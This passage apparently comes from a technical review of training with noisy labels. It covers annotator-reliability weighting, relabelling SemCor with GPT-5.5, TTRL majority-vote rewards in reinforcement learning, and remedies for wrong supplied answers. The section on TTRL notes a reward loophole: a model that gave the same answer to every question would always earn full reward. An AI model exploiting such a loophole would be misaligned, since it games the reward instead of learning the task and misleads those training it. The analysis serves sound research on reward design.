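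If the classifier gives a label a probability of 0.1 in a two-class task, the gradient under ordinary cross-entropy has size 0.9. REALM reduces it to 0.58 if the annotator's β is 0.9, and to 0.02 if β is 0.1. Labels from an unreliable annotator can therefore hardly change a prediction that the classifier already makes with high confidence.

The table shows accuracy for a 250-million-parameter model trained on real crowd workers' labels. The first two columns of results use one label per text, and the others use all the labels for each text. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each worker's error rates, then trains on the combined labels.

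| Dataset | Plain, one label | REALM, one label | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 63.7 | 67.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

REALM made no real difference on the emotions dataset, which trained raters of similar quality had labelled. Its gains on the other three datasets are probably larger than an engineer should expect, because Ghiasvand and colleagues used only the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels.

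REALM's estimates are less certain when there are only two classes. On a set of two-option questions, it gave an annotator who was right 90% of the time an estimated reliability of just 0.28. It also treats the worst annotators as guessing at random. Reversing the answers of someone who is right 10% of the time on such questions would be useful, but REALM can only ignore those answers.

An engineer could use several language models as the annotators, although the experiments used only crowd workers and simulated annotators. A single reliability parameter β per model would not show that a model is reliable except on two similar classes. If several models made the same mistakes, their agreement would make them look reliable.

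### Replacing the labels altogether

Replacing labels has succeeded most clearly in word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a business that lends money. Systems for this task train on SemCor, a corpus with about 226,000 words labelled by people. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 relabel all of it for $866, then retrained three systems from 2020 and 2021 on the new labels without changing anything else. GPT-5.5's label differed from the original for 21.3% of the words.

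| System | Older test labels: before | After | Corrected test labels: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |

People made both sets of test labels independently of the relabelling, which suggests that the systems did more than learn to imitate GPT-5.5. Labels from an open model, Gemma 4 31B, produced similar gains for $155.

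The gains were also concentrated on the words where correcting real labelling errors should help. Dictionaries of this kind list the most common sense of a word first, and the original annotators seem to have chosen that sense too often. Relabelling reduced its share of the training labels from 73.7% to 68.1%. The three systems improved by 11.7 to 17.6 points on test words whose correct sense was not the first one listed, and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest.

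GPT-5.5 could repair these labels because it was much better at the task than the systems trained on them, scoring up to 95.6% on the study's own corrected test set. Qwen2.5 7B got 40% of the Yahoo! Answers labels wrong, so replacing a set of labels with its answers could easily make them worse. Replacement is therefore the better choice when a clearly more accurate labeller is available and its mistakes differ from those in the old labels. Philippov and colleagues did not test noise-tolerant training on the original SemCor labels, so we don't know how much of the gain that training could have achieved.

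### Majority votes as answers

Reasoning models often improve through reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and training makes the solutions with the right answer more likely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach without known answers. For each question, it samples 64 solutions, takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label, and gives a reward of 1 to every solution with that answer and 0 to the rest.

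If the vote is right, this is the same as training on the correct answer. The table shows what happens with eight solutions when the vote is wrong.

| Answer | Times given | Reward from the vote | Reward it should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five other wrong answers | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight rewards are right even though the pseudo-label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and use it to explain how the method can work on hard questions. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, one model's first votes were right 37% of the time, but 92% of its rewards were right.

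The 92% reward accuracy is only about 5 points higher than what giving every solution a reward of 0 would have achieved. The model got only about 13% of its single answers right, so all-zero rewards would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

GRPO, the usual training algorithm, subtracts the average reward for the question from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each "15" scores +1.73 and every other answer scores −0.58. Training therefore makes the correct answer less likely, along with the five wrong answers other than "15". The benefit more likely comes from questions on which the vote is right, if what the model learns from them also helps with the others. TTRL holds a new vote at every step, so later votes benefit from the improvement.

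The gains were large on mathematics and small on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

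The models trained on the test questions without the answers. Qwen2.5-Math 7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on. On MATH-500, it did nearly as well as when trained on the correct answers, and its single answers after training were more accurate than the original model's majority votes.

Some of the improvement from TTRL may have little to do with mathematics. Before TTRL, a smaller Qwen model scored 25.9% on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% on the hardest. This small difference suggests that the model often failed for reasons other than difficulty, such as not finishing its solution. TTRL raised accuracy to 71.2% on the easiest problems but only to 39.2% on the hardest. The average response to the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

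### How a wrong answer is learned

Answers supplied by people or other models can also be wrong. In classification, every wrong label adds to the loss. But in reinforcement learning, a wrong answer affects training only if the model sometimes gives it, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* If none of the model's eight solutions matches the wrong answer, all eight get a reward of 0, so none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If two match, training makes the wrong answer more likely.

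Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the answers, either with text the model would never produce or with its own wrong answers. The table shows the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

| Share of wrong answers | Never given by the model | Given by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
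| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The model's own mistakes did more harm than random wrong answers at every noise level. Plausible wrong labels likewise hurt Khan and Misri's classifier more than random ones did. Reinforcement learning left the model worse than before training when 90% of the answers were its own mistakes, but still improved it by 10 points when 70% were, so reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of noise.

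Training also has an early phase like the one in classification. At first the model's most common answer becomes more accurate at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong supplied answers. Later the problems with wrong answers fall behind. Yang and colleagues prove that the correct answer can gain ground on mislabelled problems if it starts out more likely than the wrong one and the share of wrong answers is below

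γ*G*꜀ ÷ (γ*G*꜀ + *G*ₙ)

Here γ measures how much learning one problem helps with another, and *G*꜀ and *G*ₙ are the average strengths of the training signal on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. If *G*꜀ and *G*ₙ are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third.

Online label refinement (OLR) uses this early phase. After about five passes through the data, it replaces a supplied answer with the model's most common answer if that answer has been growing more frequent and was usually the most common in earlier rounds. Over 90% of the answers it selected were right. OLR has the same weakness as averaging predictions over time, since a wrong answer that is the most common early and keeps growing more frequent passes both tests. A wrong supplied answer may pass them because training rewards it.

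### Remedies from classification and rewards for confidence

Yang and colleagues also replaced half of the supplied answers with the model's own mistakes and tested several remedies from classification. The last four methods in the table ignore the supplied answers.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 27.7 |
| Plain training | 35.5 | 49.1 |
| Confidence penalty | 36.6 | 56.2 |
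| Label smoothing | 35.1 | 42.4 |
| Random selection of examples | 34.8 | 35.5 |
| Selection of low-loss examples | 18.1 | 22.9 |
| OLR | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| TTRL | 36.9 | 57.7 |
| Reward for self-certainty | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| Reward for low entropy, per token | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| Reward for low entropy, per sequence | 18.6 | 17.9 |

Selecting low-loss examples, which works well for random errors in classification, did worse than selecting examples at random. In reinforcement learning, a small loss often means that the model's answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A noise matrix cannot be used either, because a mathematics problem has no fixed list of possible wrong answers.

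A penalty on overconfidence, similar to COSINE's, still helped in this setting, though only slightly on mathematics. It added 7 points on other subjects, where it beat OLR.

All three methods that reward the model for being certain left it performing worse than before training. The reward rises even when the model becomes more certain of a wrong answer, and nothing in the training corrects this. These methods therefore encourage the overconfidence that COSINE's penalty tries to prevent.

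TTRL's reward is safer because separate solutions have to reach the same answer. TTRL scored 1.4 points higher on mathematics and 8.6 points higher on other subjects than plain training on answers, half of which were wrong. Its reward has a similar loophole, though, because a model that gave the same answer to every question would always match the majority and receive the full reward. Once all the solutions to a question agree, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so training on that question can no longer correct a wrong answer.

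### What more votes can fix

*MS-TTRL* (2026) studies questions with several valid answers. A plain majority vote rewards only one of these answers and treats the others as mistakes. The paper reports that most later versions of TTRL still depend on how often an answer appears.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of a majority vote into sampling variation, which arises because the model generates a limited number of solutions, and bias, which remains however many it generates. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 5 solutions is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 is right about 95% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, increasing the number of solutions from 5 to 65 lowers the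 vote's accuracy from 32% to about 5%.

Sampling variation averages out with more data, as random label flips do, while bias is more like the errors of a keyword rule. The study's method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote was close. This addresses only sampling variation, because bias generally can't be detected without outside information about the correct answers. The method matched or beat the best existing version of TTRL in 24 of 30 tests.
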